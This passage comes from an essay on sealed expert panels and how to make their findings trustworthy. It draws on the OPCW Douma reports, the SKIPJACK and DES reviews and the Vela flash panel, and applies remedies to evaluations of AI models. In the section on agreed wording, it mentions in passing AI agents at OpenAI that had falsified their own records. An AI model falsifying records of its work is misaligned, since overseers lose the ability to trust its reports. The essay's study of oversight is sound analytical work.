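The OPCW commissioned outside investigators to look into the leaks. In February 2020 they found that Henderson and Whelan, whom the OPCW called Inspectors A and B, had breached their duties of confidentiality. Arias said that the two "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". According to the OPCW, Henderson had played a minor supporting role and was not a member of the mission. Whelan never went to the sites in Douma and left the organisation in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis.

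The inquiry dealt with confidentiality and did not settle whether managers had edited the drafts fairly. A finding that someone leaked a document does not establish whether the document was right.

Henderson's best argument is that, apart from one paramedic, the core team that finished the final report had not been to Douma, as he complained in a leaked memo. If that is true, the people who had examined the scene had little influence on the published description of it. The OPCW's best answer is that it sought further expert analysis, which agreed with its conclusion, and that the two dissenters had not seen everything that came in after the summer of 2018. Any large inquiry discards some drafts, and the people who wrote them will tend to see this as suppression.

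#### The attribution report of 2023

In January 2023 the OPCW's attribution team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. It said that the one on the roof had ruptured and rapidly released chlorine at very high concentration, killing 43 people whom the team could name. The other had leaked slowly and hurt few people. The team had reviewed more than 19,000 files, statements from 66 witnesses and data on 70 samples. It had also investigated the theory that rebels staged the scene, and found nothing concrete to support it. Syria and Russia, which had opposed the team's creation, rejected the finding.

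The very high concentration is a possible answer to the toxicologists, since people who breathe enough chlorine may collapse before they can get out. Anyone who argues that the scene was staged also has to explain how the rebels assembled dozens of bodies during a bombardment and got so many witnesses to keep up the story.

The evidence that the Syrian air force carried out a chlorine attack is therefore strong, and considerably stronger than in 2019. It still supports a finding on reasonable grounds, not proof beyond reasonable doubt. Nobody carried out autopsies for the OPCW, nobody had custody of the site for the first two weeks, and the second team belonged to the same organisation as the first and used many of the same samples. In the earlier model, the second team resembles a second panel that the same bad evidence could mislead, although its new witnesses and expert studies made it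 partly independent.

The evidence about the process is less flattering to the OPCW. The leaked documents show that managers circulated a draft with firmer claims than its main author accepted, and that the final report concealed a disagreement among the organisation's own staff. They do not show that anyone knowingly published a false conclusion. A former inspector said that American officials had met the team to press the case against Syria, but the public evidence for that is mostly the inspector's own account. The OPCW seems to have been right about the attack even though it handled dissent badly.

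The poor handling still did damage, because governments that wanted to reject the finding could quote Henderson, the OPCW's own engineer, and truthfully say that the OPCW had not told them about his view. The 2019 report could have included a page on his argument and the outside experts' answer while disclosing very little new information.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Wording agreed in advance

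The parties can agree on a short list of possible findings before the panel sees any evidence. The list might include "the records show compliance", "the records show a violation" and "the records do not settle the question", with a test for each. This makes it harder to soften a conclusion at the last minute, because everyone can see if the panel has departed from the list. The list reveals almost nothing secret and speeds up the final drafting.

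Rivals may spend months at the beginning arguing over the list. The list will also fit badly if the panel finds something nobody expected, like the agents at OpenAI that had falsified their own records. The panel therefore needs the right to add a paragraph in its own words, which the host will want to negotiate.

#### A statement about deletions

The panel can state whether the host deleted anything and whether the deletions affect its conclusions, as METR does and the investigators at OpenAI did. The statement takes a few hours to write. If it is a single sentence about the whole report, a competitor can learn at most that something important was deleted. If the panel comments on each deletion separately, competitors will know which ones to study, so the panel may have to comment on them in groups.

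The host must not be able to delete the statement itself. Sato, a METR staff member, gave a useful example in an online discussion of METR's report on GPT-5, saying that METR had removed details of a checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report, and that none of this had changed the report's conclusions or tone. A list like that lets readers judge whether the claim is plausible, but they still depend on the panel's view of what is important and learn nothing about evidence the host never showed the panel.

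#### Signed minority opinions

Members who disagree should be able to say so in the published report and sign their names. They would follow the same secrecy rules as the majority, so they could write "I do not think the damage to the cylinder is consistent with a fall" without publishing the measurements. Agreeing on the extra deletions might take a week or two. A serious dissent will sometimes rest entirely on secret information, and the member can then say little more than that the evidence did not convince them.

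How much a dissent should change readers' confidence in a finding depends on who writes it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a panel's finding against a government is wrong. A neutral member would object to 60% of wrong findings and 5% of correct ones. If that member objects, the chance that the finding is wrong rises to 75%. A member appointed by the accused government might object to 95% of wrong findings and 90% of correct ones, so that member's objection raises the chance only to about 21%. Panels with nominees from both sides will therefore produce many dissents that readers should mostly ignore, and a few, from members who disagree with their own government, that readers should take very seriously.

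Signing also exposes members to reprisals. An engineer who contradicts their own government may lose their security clearance and their career. A panel could let members dissent anonymously, but readers could not then tell whether an objection was predictable or surprising given the dissenter's nationality.

The published version must also include any dissent. The classified American intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons recorded that the State Department's intelligence bureau did not find a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The public paper issued that month left out this dissent.

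#### A confidential full report

The panel can give the parties its full report and the public a summary, as the OPCW did after the Salisbury poisoning. The parties can then object if the summary misrepresents the report. This takes little extra time, because the panel has to write the full report anyway, but every additional reader could leak it. Rival parties would also see each other's secrets unless the panel prepared a separate edition for each.

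The full report should go to at least one body that can act against the host's wishes, such as a regulator. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report on the results of its enclave test of a Google model, but published no safety score. The confidential report may help Google fix its model, but it does not help anyone who has to decide whether to rely on Google.

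#### A second panel

A second panel with the same access could repeat the whole analysis. It would catch mistakes that drafting rules cannot, such as an error in a model of a falling cylinder. It is also the most burdensome remedy. METR needed about 11 weeks of data for its November assessment. A second team working afterwards could add another 11 weeks, and by then the AI models would have changed. A team working at the same time would add little delay but would roughly double the number of people who know the secrets.

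If the concern is the published account rather than the analysis, a much smaller check may be enough. One or two readers with access to the panel's private report, drafts and members could decide whether the public version represents them fairly. METR can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions, but nobody outside the two organisations then rules on the dispute. An independent reader could do so within days. At the OPCW in February 2019, such a reader could have read Henderson's paper, the outside experts' studies and the draft report in perhaps two weeks, and asked the mission to add the missing page.

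## What later disclosure showed about sealed findings

Sometimes the evidence behind a sealed finding comes out years later, and outsiders can check what the panel told them. Such cases are few and not a random sample, because governments tend to release files once the secrets have lost their value and may never release the most embarrassing ones. Outsiders therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often panels are right, but they can learn from them how a finding can go wrong.

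### Five outsiders and a secret cipher

In April 1993 the US government announced an encryption system for telephones and other devices, built around the Clipper chip. The chip would scramble calls with SKIPJACK, a secret cipher designed by the NSA, but police with legal authority could recover the key to a call. Cryptographers usually trust a cipher only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and nobody outside the government could test this one. The president therefore promised that outside experts would examine the cipher and publish their findings.

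The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited 11 experts, who would need security clearances, and six declined. The five who accepted, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), wrote the *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*. Stephen Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers. The NSA had cleared Walter Tuchman in the 1970s for IBM's work on an earlier standard cipher, which he led. David Maher worked for AT&T and, during the review, kept working on a secure telephone device that used the chip. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government had agreed to buy a significant quantity of these devices. AT&T therefore stood to gain from a favourable finding.

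The panel had very good access to the cipher. The designer explained every feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the agency's own attempts to break it. But the panel met for only six days in June and July, with individual work in between, and published its report on 28 July. Its members ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer, which NSA staff helped to program. They acknowledged that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would take many years of work, so they had concentrated on reviewing how the agency designed and tested the cipher.

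They reached three conclusions:

- There was no significant risk that anyone would break SKIPJACK by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years.
- There was no significant risk of a shortcut, meaning an attack much faster than trying every key.
- The cipher's design had to stay secret to protect law enforcement and national security, but its strength did not depend on that secrecy.

The report was interim. The panel planned a final report on the whole system, parts of which the government was still designing. No final report seems to have followed, but the government approved the system as a federal standard in February 1994.

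#### A way around the police key

Two months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in the part of the system that gave police access. Each call began with a 128-bit block containing the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip used the checksum to test whether the block was valid, and would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid block.

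The receiving chip could not check the serial number or the encrypted key, because it did not have the sending chip's secrets. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed, which took about that many tries. The receiving chip would accept the forged block and the call would go ahead with strong encryption, but the block would contain nothing that let the police listen.

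Blaze had no access to the classified design. The NSA had lent him a card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. He worked out the weakness by experiment. The panel had heard a briefing on the structure of the block. Its members may or may not have noticed the problem, but they had postponed their conclusions about this part of the system.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* correctly pointed out that the trick did not help anyone read other people's calls. The trick also took up to half an hour, too long for an ordinary telephone call. NIST added that government researchers had known and accepted that a determined user could defeat police access. That is a fair defence of the engineers, but it also means the government knew about a limit that mattered to anyone judging whether the system would work as promised.

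#### The cipher in public

The NSA declassified SKIPJACK on 24 June 1998, after the government had given up on Clipper. Eli Biham and other researchers in Israel posted their first analysis the next day, according to *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov et al., 1998). Within about a week they could break a version of the cipher without three of its 320 XOR operations (a simple way of combining bits), in seconds on an ordinary computer.

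Their best-known result concerns the cipher's rounds, the repeated steps in which it scrambles a message. SKIPJACK has 32, and Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, describe an attack on 31 of them. It uses pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way:

1. The researchers found a pattern of differences that can never appear after 24 rounds, whatever the key.
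2. The attacker collects encrypted pairs and works out which keys would have produced the impossible pattern. Those keys must be wrong.
3. This eliminates about seven-eighths of all keys, and the attacker tries the rest one by one.

The attack takes about 2⁷⁸ encryptions, a quarter of the 2⁸⁰ needed to try every key. It also needs at least 17 billion messages chosen by the attacker and more than two billion gigabytes of memory. Against all 32 rounds, each pair eliminates far fewer keys for the same effort, and the method becomes slower than trying every key.

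The panel's conclusion about shortcuts therefore held, although an attack was found on 31 of the 32 rounds. A cryptographer later claimed an attack on all 32, but in 2009 he co-wrote a paper acknowledging that none was known. The panel could hardly have tested for the 31-round attack, because nobody had yet published the general method. Its finding also didn't cover the margin of safety, which a cautious user would have wanted to know.

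The panel's forecast about trying every key has held up less well. SKIPJACK keys have 80 bits, 24 more than those of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's existing cipher for unclassified data. Each extra bit doubles the work. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, offsetting 24 doublings takes 36 years, so SKIPJACK would cost as much to break in 2029 as DES did in 1993. This was reassuring only if DES was hard to break in 1993, which the panel inferred from the fact that nobody had shown they could break it.

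In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. By the panel's rule, the same money would be enough to break SKIPJACK in 2034. A government with a thousand times as much could do it about 15 years sooner, in 2019, only 26 years after the panel wrote. NIST stopped approving SKIPJACK for new encryption after 2010. Because the panel had published its arithmetic, any reader could redo this part of the work without a clearance.

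The finding on shortcuts held up because it answered a narrow question about something the panel had seen in full. Clipper's ability to protect callers while letting the police listen depended on chips, agencies and procedures that were unfinished or outside the review. Brickell and colleagues had made that limit clear, and anyone who took their approval of the cipher as approval of Clipper misunderstood what they had examined.

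### The Senate's summary on the Data Encryption Standard

DES had been the subject of an earlier sealed inquiry. IBM designed the cipher in the 1970s, with advice from the NSA, and it became a federal standard in 1977. Academic critics suspected that the NSA had shortened the key and hidden a trapdoor (a secret way to break the cipher) in the design. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had its staff investigate. They interviewed scientists and officials from the NSA, IBM and elsewhere and analysed more than 200 pages of documents. The study is classified, and the public received only the committee's four-page *Unclassified Summary* (1978).

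The committee cleared the NSA of tampering. It said the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, had "indirectly assisted" with the design of the cipher's lookup tables (S-boxes), and had certified that it knew of no mathematical weakness. It also reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

#### Key length

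Decades later the NSA declassified an internal history, Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, drew on it to report that the NSA had tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. The NSA and IBM compromised on 56. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as a 56-bit key and 65,536 times as many as a 48-bit key.

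In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, publicly called the charge that the agency weakened DES "totally false". He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the agency had wanted a cipher that would protect people and companies from anyone except a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort. The agency also wanted to keep reading foreign governments' messages.

The committee's sentence about key length was therefore accurate but left out the most important part. Readers learned that the NSA had thought a shorter key sufficient, but not that it had wanted an even shorter one or that it had its own motive. The classified study may have explained this, and the committee may have removed it from the summary to protect the NSA's methods, or nobody may have told the staff. The history carries a notice that its conclusions are the author's own, but Inman's later account supports it on the motive.

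#### The lookup tables

Later disclosure supported the committee on the S-boxes. Scientists at a 1977 government workshop had judged DES sound but complained that IBM would not reveal all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive information that had come up in testing, which a suspicious reader could take as a sign of a trapdoor.

Coppersmith, one of the designers, published the criteria 17 years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He explained that by 1974 the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by following how a difference between two messages changes from round to round, and that they designed the S-boxes to resist it. One rule was that a given input difference to an S-box could produce any particular output difference in at most a quarter of cases. If an attacker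 has to predict the output differences at 20 S-boxes that behave independently, the prediction will succeed at most once in 4²⁰ tries, or about once in a trillion.

IBM and the NSA kept the DES design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a technique that was useful against many other ciphers. Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own design, but readers did not have to rely on his word that DES resisted the technique unusually well. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had discovered differential cryptanalysis independently, had already shown this.

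The NSA had certified only that DES was free of mathematical weaknesses "to the best of their knowledge", however, and this assurance was weaker than it looked. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published a different method, linear cryptanalysis, which the S-boxes resisted less well. It needed about 2⁴³ messages whose contents the attacker already knew, too many for most practical purposes.

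#### The estimate of five to ten years

The key was the first part of DES to fail. In June 1997 volunteers who had linked thousands of ordinary computers over the internet found a DES key after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. *Brute Force* (Curtin, 2005) describes their effort. A year later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine also found a DES key.

That was 19 years after the Senate summary, so the estimate of five to ten years held up as far as the public knows. An intelligence agency could have secretly built such a machine much earlier. One scientist had predicted at a 1976 workshop that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key within a day. Few companies would have spent that much to read a bank's messages, but a large government might have.

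The committee had also said that it could not settle the scientific argument about how long an attack would take, and advised the government to keep watching for faster computers. Yet the government reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1988 and 1993. The committee had made no promises about the key beyond 1988, so people who still relied on it in 1997 could not blame the committee.

### The flash over the southern ocean

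On 22 September 1979 the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash from somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces this pattern because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball and then becomes transparent. By the usual count, Vela satellites had recorded 41 such flashes before, and other evidence had confirmed that each was a nuclear test. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel.

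A National Security Council paper written a month later, since declassified, says the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that a small nuclear explosion had taken place. But the satellite was ten years old and no radioactive debris had turned up, so Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, asked a panel of nine scientists to review the evidence.

Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had once run the Pentagon's research agency, chaired the panel. Its members included Luis Alvarez, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics; Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb; and Wolfgang Panofsky, who had led the building of Stanford's particle accelerator. The others were Riccardo Giacconi, Richard Muller, William Donn, Allen Peterson and F. Williams Sarles, who between them knew about satellites, astronomy, the upper atmosphere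 and pressure waves in air. The panel could use both classified and unclassified data. Its task was to look for supporting evidence and to consider whether a malfunction or a natural event could have caused the signal. It did not have to decide who might have set off a bomb.

#### The panel's reasoning

The satellite had two light sensors pointing at the Earth. During the second part of the flash, their brightness readings differed in a way that the panel did not expect from a distant explosion. A source close to the satellite could produce a stronger reading in one sensor than in the other. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. Vela satellites had recorded many other unexplained signals.

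The panel also looked at other possible traces of an explosion. For example, the radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico had detected a ripple in the upper atmosphere that morning, but the panel found the link to the flash too uncertain. The panel concluded in its May 1980 report that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", though it could not rule one out. The White House published an unclassified version that summer.

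Other government experts disagreed. The Defense Intelligence Agency and scientists at the weapons laboratories thought a nuclear test was the likely explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory studied sounds picked up by underwater microphones and also concluded there had been an explosion, probably near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. It finished its study at the end of June, a month after the date on the panel's report, so the panel could not have used the finished version.

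#### Declassified papers and later studies

Carter's diary, published in 2010, records in an entry from February 1980 a growing belief among his scientists that Israel had tested a bomb at sea. The White House released the panel's contrary finding a few months later. This does not show that anyone told the panel what to say, and its members' reputations did not depend on Carter. But an administration trying to protect the peace between Israel and Egypt would certainly have found a meteoroid the more convenient explanation. A confirmed test could also have triggered sanctions under a 1977 American law.

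The most detailed reanalysis comes from Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish physicist, and Christopher Wright, an Australian astronomer. In 2017 they used newly declassified papers to compare the disputed signal with Vela 6911's records of known explosions. The satellite's two sensors had also disagreed during the second part of those flashes, although the disagreement started later than in the disputed signal. De Geer and Wright also argued that most debris from a meteoroid would have flown away from the sensors' field of view, and noted that the panel had published no model of how its explanation would work.

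The panel's conclusion rested largely on the disagreement between the sensors, and an example with invented numbers shows how sensitive such a conclusion can be. Suppose an analyst puts the odds at nine to one in favor of an explosion before considering the disagreement. If the analyst thinks a source near the satellite is 20 times as likely as an explosion to produce the disagreement, the odds become 9 to 20, or about a 31% chance of an explosion. If this satellite's records show that the disagreement is common in real explosions, and a nearby source is only three times as likely to produce it, the odds become 9 to 3, or a 75% chance.

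Lester Van Middlesworth, a scientist in Tennessee who tested animal thyroids from many countries, found traces of iodine-131 in sheep slaughtered near Melbourne in the autumn of 1979. Half of any iodine-131 decays every eight days, so it must have been produced recently. In 2018 De Geer and Wright found that the weather could have carried fallout from a small test in the southern Indian Ocean to where the sheep had grazed. They also used declassified letters describing the Navy's underwater recordings.

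The case for a nuclear test now looks stronger than the case for a meteoroid, but it is still incomplete. Aircraft searching for debris found none, the iodine was faint and could in principle have had another source, and the full Navy study remains closed, so outsiders cannot reanalyse the sounds. It is also unclear who was responsible. Israel is most often suspected, because South Africa does not appear to have had a complete bomb ready in September 1979, but Israel has never said it tested one.

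### Four kinds of failure

| Finding | Analysis | Scope | Missing evidence | Overreading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SKIPJACK, 1993 | Sound on shortcuts; too confident about trying every key | The cipher, without the chip or police access | A long independent attempt to break the cipher | Treating approval of the cipher as approval of Clipper |
| DES, 1978 | The estimate of five to ten years held up, as far as the public knows | The NSA's conduct; the committee left the scientific dispute open | IBM's design criteria; from the public summary, the NSA's request for 48 bits and its motive | Relying on the estimate long after it had run out |
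| Vela, 1980 | Probably gave too much weight to the disagreement between the sensors | Whether there was an explosion, leaving aside who was responsible | The finished Navy study, debris and perhaps the sheep data | Treating "probably not" as "no" |

Careful readers could have avoided overreading the findings when they were published, because each panel stated the limits of its finding. But they needed the files to learn about the missing evidence. Of the three findings, only the Vela panel's main conclusion now looks wrong, and nobody has shown that a member of that panel acted in bad faith. In terms of the earlier model, that case looks more like a low probability of detection (d) than a high probability of an unfaithful report (q).

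### Designing a later opening

In all three cases, disclosure came when it suited the owner of the secret or when someone else had made secrecy pointless. IBM, for example, disclosed its criteria after Biham and Shamir had published differential cryptanalysis. None of the panels worked under a promise that its files would be checked on a set date, so the cases are weak evidence about how such a promise would affect behaviour. The reasons to expect an effect are mostly theoretical.

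#### A fixed date

A panel member who knows that the file will open has a reason not to distort the finding today, but that reason weakens as the delay grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that distorting a finding would gain the member 1, that exposure would lose them 10, and that opening the file has a 50% chance of exposing the distortion. If the file opened at once, the expected loss would be 5, and the member would not distort the finding. If the member discounts future losses at 7% a year (dividing by 1.07 for each year of delay), the expected loss from an opening after 30 years is only about 0.66, which is less than the gain. In this example, the prospect of opening the file stops deterring the member once the delay exceeds about 24 years.

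A relying party can take this into account straight away, years before anyone opens the file. In the earlier example, if a government lowers q from 0.2 to 0.1 because it finds the opening date credible, its estimate of the probability of a violation after a finding of compliance falls from 6.8% to 4.7%. A government that would leave the agreement at 5% would then stay in it.

The opening date has to be binding, however. The United States has a general rule that classified records become public after 25 years, but agencies can exempt sensitive ones, and the Navy's study of the Vela sounds has not been released under that rule. Using a right to request documents is also slow. Schneier (2021), in *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, linked to a paper from a 1996 issue of an NSA journal, whose author's name was still classified. According to a reader's comment on that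 page, the request was made in November 2009 and the final reply came in April 2021. The inventory of weapons from Northern Ireland has no opening date.

The right delay depends on the secret. A company's training methods may be of little use to competitors after a few years, whereas a warhead design could help a bomb-maker for generations. The parties could set a separate date for each kind of document and open a file early if its secret became public elsewhere. Under such a rule, IBM's design criteria could have come out around 1991. The US government might also have released its secret formulas for Soviet test yields once the dispute about them ended.

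#### Several keepers

Someone has to keep the file intact until the disclosure date. On the day it publishes its conclusions, the panel should deposit the evidence it used, a list of what it asked for and did not get, its drafts and any dissent, because a file assembled later can leave things out. Everyone who relies on the conclusions can hold a fingerprint of the deposit, which would reveal a later change.

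Under Clipper, two agencies each held half of every chip's secret key, and both halves were needed to reconstruct it. For example, if the key is 1011 and one agency holds the random string 0110, the other holds 1101, which has a 1 wherever the first two strings differ. Neither half alone reveals anything about the key, which is good protection against a dishonest keeper. But if one agency loses its half or refuses to hand it over, the key can't be reconstructed. A panel's archive would be safer with the scheme described earlier, in which any two of three keepers can open it.

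No arrangement of keys can enforce a delay, because two keepers who cooperate could open the file on the first day. Mathematicians have tried to build the delay into the encryption itself. In 1999 Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, published a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years of continuous computing to solve. A programmer solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. A panel's archive therefore needs keepers with opposing interests, and a rule that it opens on the set date unless they jointly agree to a short, published extension.

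#### An audit before the date

A small team could also check some findings early, under the same secrecy rules as the panel. If a lottery picks one finding in five for audit after two years, the dishonest member above faces an expected loss of about 0.87 from the audit alone, which is still less than the benefit of 1. Opening the other four-fifths after 30 years raises the expected loss to about 1.4, so the two measures together can deter someone whom neither would deter alone.

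Audits chosen by lottery would also provide an estimate of how often panels are wrong, which the historical cases cannot. The estimate would be rough at first. If auditors check ten of 40 findings and find no mistakes, there could still be nine bad ones among the 40, since the auditors would have about a 5% chance of missing all nine. The auditors should publish the result for every finding they draw, including those they confirm, or readers will again see a selected sample.

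#### Where delay does not help

Opening a sealed file later cannot change a decision that has already been made. If Israel did test a bomb in 1979, the time for sanctions was 1980, and an article published in 2017 came too late to help. The problem would be worse with AI, because a model can be obsolete before an audit begins. A government deciding this month whether a rival has broken an agreement benefits from future disclosure only if the prospect of it makes the panel more careful now.

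That care also has drawbacks. Members who expect historians to read their notes may keep their doubts out of writing, or may add so many qualifications that the finding is useless. The inspected party may also hand over less if it knows the file will be opened, so a date that lowers q can lower d as well. And a disclosure date does little to prevent honest mistakes. The members of the Ruina panel probably believed what they wrote, and a promise to open their files in 2005 would not have given them the Navy's finished study, though waiting another month or two might have.
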